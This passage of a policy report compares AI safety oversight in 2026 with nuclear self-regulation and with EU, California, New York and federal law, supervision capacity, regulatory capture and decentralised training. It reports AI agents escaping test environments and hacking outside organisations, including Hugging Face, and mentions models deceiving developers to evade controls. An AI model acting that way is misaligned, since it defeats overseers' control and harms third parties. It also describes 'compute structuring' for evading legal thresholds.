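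Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that a company can do more to raise others' standards when it leads, and that leading also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and he thinks the safety gains don't justify the race to superintelligence.

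By early December, Anthropic had more outside checks and OpenAI had paused after accidents, but there was no sign of a common slower pace. A shared slowdown would have been hard to prove anyway, because no company had set a baseline or a target.

### How nuclear operators police one another

American nuclear power companies are the best-known example of an industry policing itself. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they feared that another accident at any plant would destroy the industry. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

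About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at a plant and then grades it. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. A bad grade is also expensive, because an insurer that the operators jointly own considers the grades when setting premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership. Federal law adds to the pressure by making all the operators share the cost of a very large accident at any plant.

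The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with its own inspectors at the plants and the power to shut a reactor down. This backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing report, and the company's top executives left.

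Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the decades after 1979, though INPO was not solely responsible, because the commission had also tightened its rules. Both organizations have missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

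| | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Who learns the result | Other companies' chief executives as well as the plant's owner | A committee of the company's own board |
| Cost of a bad result | Higher insurance premiums and pressure from other operators | None specified |
| Regulator behind it | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None |

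The accord lacks peer inspection, an insurer that charges careless companies more, and a regulator that can shut them down. Its regular meetings could develop into something like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Amodei has already urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, as nuclear operators learned to do after one another's accidents.

But AI companies would find this harder. Most nuclear operators in 1979 sold electricity in separate regions, so they could show one another their mistakes without losing customers. OpenAI engineers who inspected Anthropic would see their closest competitor's methods. AI companies might prefer to have an independent body such as METR inspect them and share only its grades and lessons.

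INPO does not tell its members how quickly to build reactors either, so copying it would improve safety practices without settling how fast AI should be developed. The AI companies could organise inspections and shared insurance themselves, but they could not give anyone the power to shut them down. Opponents have blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory.

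## Several developers under public law: the EU code and US state laws

A company can skip the audits it promised at the White House in September 2026 without breaking any law. By contrast, the European Union, California and New York have passed AI safety laws that officials can enforce. These laws let several developers operate and rely on each to write much of its own safety standard.

### What the three laws require

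The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, describes one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework for dealing with four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company decides how much risk to accept and explains its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral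 and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They can change it, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, copies much of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

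| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety standard | The Act sets general duties, the code adds detail, and the company writes its framework | The company | The company |
| What the company reports | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
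| Who receives the reports | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who may inspect | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | No agency has a general right to | The new office will assess large developers |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
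| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Requests for information, but no known fine | No known penalty | Not yet in force |

None of these laws requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model or limits how fast it may develop the next one.

Companies know their models best and can update a test faster than a legislature can amend a law, so there is an advantage to letting them write their own frameworks. But a company can also promise little, which leaves it with few commitments to violate. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. An official rule can also be ambiguous, but the company accused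 of breaking it would not have written it.

Fines can be much larger in the EU than in California. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion in the EU, or 3 percent of its turnover. In California, one violation would cost a large developer at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent there than the fine.

### The first European investigations

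The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can get access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

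In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

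The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act excludes models used for research and development before a developer places them on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap because the Act's drafters had finished products in mind. The defence would be weaker if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale in Europe.

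California's law goes further in covering internal use, since large developers must summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use themselves. But it also has a gap, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it fell under a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

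### The federal position and the blocked bill

The US government relies mainly on voluntary testing. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may submit frontier models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

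Several members of Congress have tried to replace this with a law:

- In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In July came *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Representative Trahan, which includes a model evading its developer's control among the risks it covers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, reports that companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm at all. That would close the gap in California's definition.
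- In September senators discussed a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would also have overridden state laws.

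Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, first reported that the Senate talks had stalled by the end of September and that it was unclear whether a bipartisan bill would appear before the November election. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his own Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and the result is little guide to how many senators supported it.

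Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Warner wanted an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz said this gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws.

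Complying with a single national standard would cost developers less than complying with fifty state ones, but replacing the state laws with a weak federal standard would remove the main AI safety duties that American developers now have. Having several rule-makers offers some of the same protection as having several developers, because if one state defines an incident badly, as California arguably did, another can define it better.

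### Is one developer easier to supervise?

Supervisors have too few people. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. According to Huxiu, the office sent its first requests to more than 30 developers, so there are about two of those 72 people per developer. There would be 12 per developer if they concentrated on the six most capable, and all 72 could supervise a sole developer.

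However, the workload would not shrink as much as these figures suggest. Inspectors need biologists, hackers and good tests whether they supervise one company or ten. If, to use invented numbers, this common work took 30 people and each company needed another six, one developer would need 36 inspectors and five would need 60, which is two-thirds more rather than five times as many. A merged developer might also train as many models as the separate companies had, leaving just as much to inspect.

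Having several developers makes some parts of supervision easier, partly because a regulator can compare them, which economists call yardstick competition. The regulator of water companies in England and Wales judges each company's costs partly against the others', and the law lets the authorities block a merger that would leave the regulator too few companies to compare. An inspector of AI companies could do the same. If one company's agents escape their test environments in 30 percent of tests and its rivals' agents in 5 percent, the company probably has a problem it could fix. If there were only one developer, an inspector would not know whether 30 percent reflected carelessness or was the best anyone could do. Comparison works less well when every company has the same weakness, and in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had agents escape their test environments.

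Rivals also employ experts who do not work for the company under inspection. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, and Anthropic found some OpenAI models more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. Governments can find some expertise elsewhere. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a simple majority can issue an alert that allows the Commission to investigate a model. But few of these experts will have trained a frontier model, and a monopolist could hire many of those who had.

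The third benefit of having several developers is that customers have a substitute if one withdraws its model. When Anthropic turned off its newest models in June 2026, its customers could buy from OpenAI or Google. If every hospital and bank relied on one developer, a government would hesitate to recall that developer's model even for a good reason. American prosecutors have faced a similar problem with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002, leaving only four large firms. Three years later, prosecutors chose not to indict KPMG over illegal tax shelters, partly because losing another firm would have hurt its clients and the market.

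The best argument for a single developer is that, with several, inspectors have to catch fatal mistakes at every company. If they have a 90 percent chance of catching a fatal mistake at one company, and each of five companies makes such a mistake independently, the chance of catching all five is only 59 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require catching about 98 percent of the mistakes at each company, and being able to compare rivals may not improve inspections that much. For mistakes that a recall can fix, the ability to switch suppliers matters more.

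Keeping a single developer also requires finding any hidden projects, which is harder than inspecting companies that publish their safety frameworks and sell their products openly.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator may be captured, or come to serve the industry it supervises, because the industry supplies its information, offers its staff better jobs or helps to elect the politicians who oversee it. Several companies can capture a regulator together if they want the same thing. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million. After heavy lobbying, the governor obtained amendments that dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. She also wanted the law to match California's, so the change does not prove capture, but the companies got much of what they had asked for.

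But competitors do not always agree. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while other technology companies lobbied against it. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, when investors and an OpenAI co-founder were financing a rival group that opposed state laws. Legislators could at least hear informed companies contradict one another. A monopolist could spend as much on lobbying, with no competitor to point out what it had left out.

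A government project would have an even more basic problem if one body both developed the technology and regulated it, as the American Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. Congress split up the commission in the 1970s, largely because critics thought promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating its safety.

Outside auditors can be captured too, since the company they inspect usually pays them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's own auditors report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent. Their independence would be easier to judge if they had several clients. If there were only one developer to audit, an auditor could hardly afford to lose it as a client.

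### A constitution for AI

One response to capture is distributed oversight, in which several independent bodies each hold part of the power to check developers. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) extend this idea by counting AI as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, although some advanced systems have become centres of power. Their argument rests on what these systems do, such as approving loans or deciding what news people see, and not on whether the systems are conscious or deserve rights.

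They divide power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They propose using the separation of powers and federalism from constitutional law to spread authority over AI across institutions and levels of government, so that each of the four actors would limit the others. For example, a legislature might write the rules, an agency test the models and a court decide on a recall. Warner's board would have both set standards and examined models, so Cruz's request for independent judges is closer to a constitutional design in this respect.

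Their criticism of existing law fits the European investigations well. The AI Act borrows heavily from product safety law, which imposes most duties at the point of sale, and the Hugging Face break-in happened before that point. It is less clear that making AI an actor would help. A constitution restrains officials partly because they can lose their jobs or go to prison, but neither can happen to a model, so any penalty must still fall on the company. A model could check its developer only if the developer had trained it to refuse illegal orders, as Ajeya Cotra proposed. If one company had trained all the models, the fourth actor might be an extension of that company.

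Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies. It would not bind a developer in China.

### Open weights and developers abroad

A recall works when the developer runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot remove copies of published weights that people already have. The AI Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, though not those that pose a systemic risk. Developers of these riskier open models have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones, but regulators have to enforce those duties before publication, when the Act's authority is weakest.

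The Act also covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe, and they must appoint a representative there. Officials can contact the representative, but they have much less power over a company with no European assets or sales, which could ignore a fine. In California, a foreign developer with revenue below $500 million would be exempt from most of SB 53's duties, however capable its model. When the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, anyone in Europe or California could download them.

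The Commission may hesitate to use its largest fines against OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it wins the legal argument, because American companies have the support of a powerful government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a "very big price", Soares reports.

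### Training spread over many sites

Regulators can find frontier developers because training a large model takes so many chips and so much electricity, usually in a few enormous data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines what happens if training spreads beyond them. In distributed training, one company uses data centres in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Regulators can still easily identify the company and order it to stop. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers over the internet, and in the ideal case nobody is in charge.

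Both rely on giving each site a copy of the model and part of the data. The sites train separately, then combine what their copies have learned. They used to have to do this constantly, which required extremely fast connections, but newer methods can cut the communication by a factor of up to 500. When volunteers on different continents trained a model called INTELLECT-1, their computers combined results only once every 38 minutes.

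Splitting training among cloud companies could help a developer hide from the law. For example, a developer could train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over California's threshold, but divide the work equally among four companies. Each company would see only 3 × 10²⁵ operations and have no reason to think the law covers the model. The law would still apply to the total, but an official would have to combine the four companies' records to discover it. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and warn that developers could also disguise the pattern of communication.

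A fully decentralised network would also have no off-switch. If the police seized some of its computers, the rest could reorganise and continue, and there might be no company to fine. Nobody had built a fully decentralised network when the paper appeared.

Such projects were then far from the frontier. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion words or word fragments. By the usual estimate, its training took 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. Large companies can also adopt any new training method, and they own far more chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect that these companies will stay ahead and that export controls on chips will remain useful. Even someone with a copy of a powerful model needs expensive hardware to run it for many users, which gives regulators another way to intervene.

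Decentralised training could also limit the power of the largest companies by letting people build and own models together. A government that wanted only one developer would have to suppress these projects. If it regulated several developers instead, it could leave the projects alone while they remained well behind the frontier, and assign its few inspectors to the companies with the most chips.
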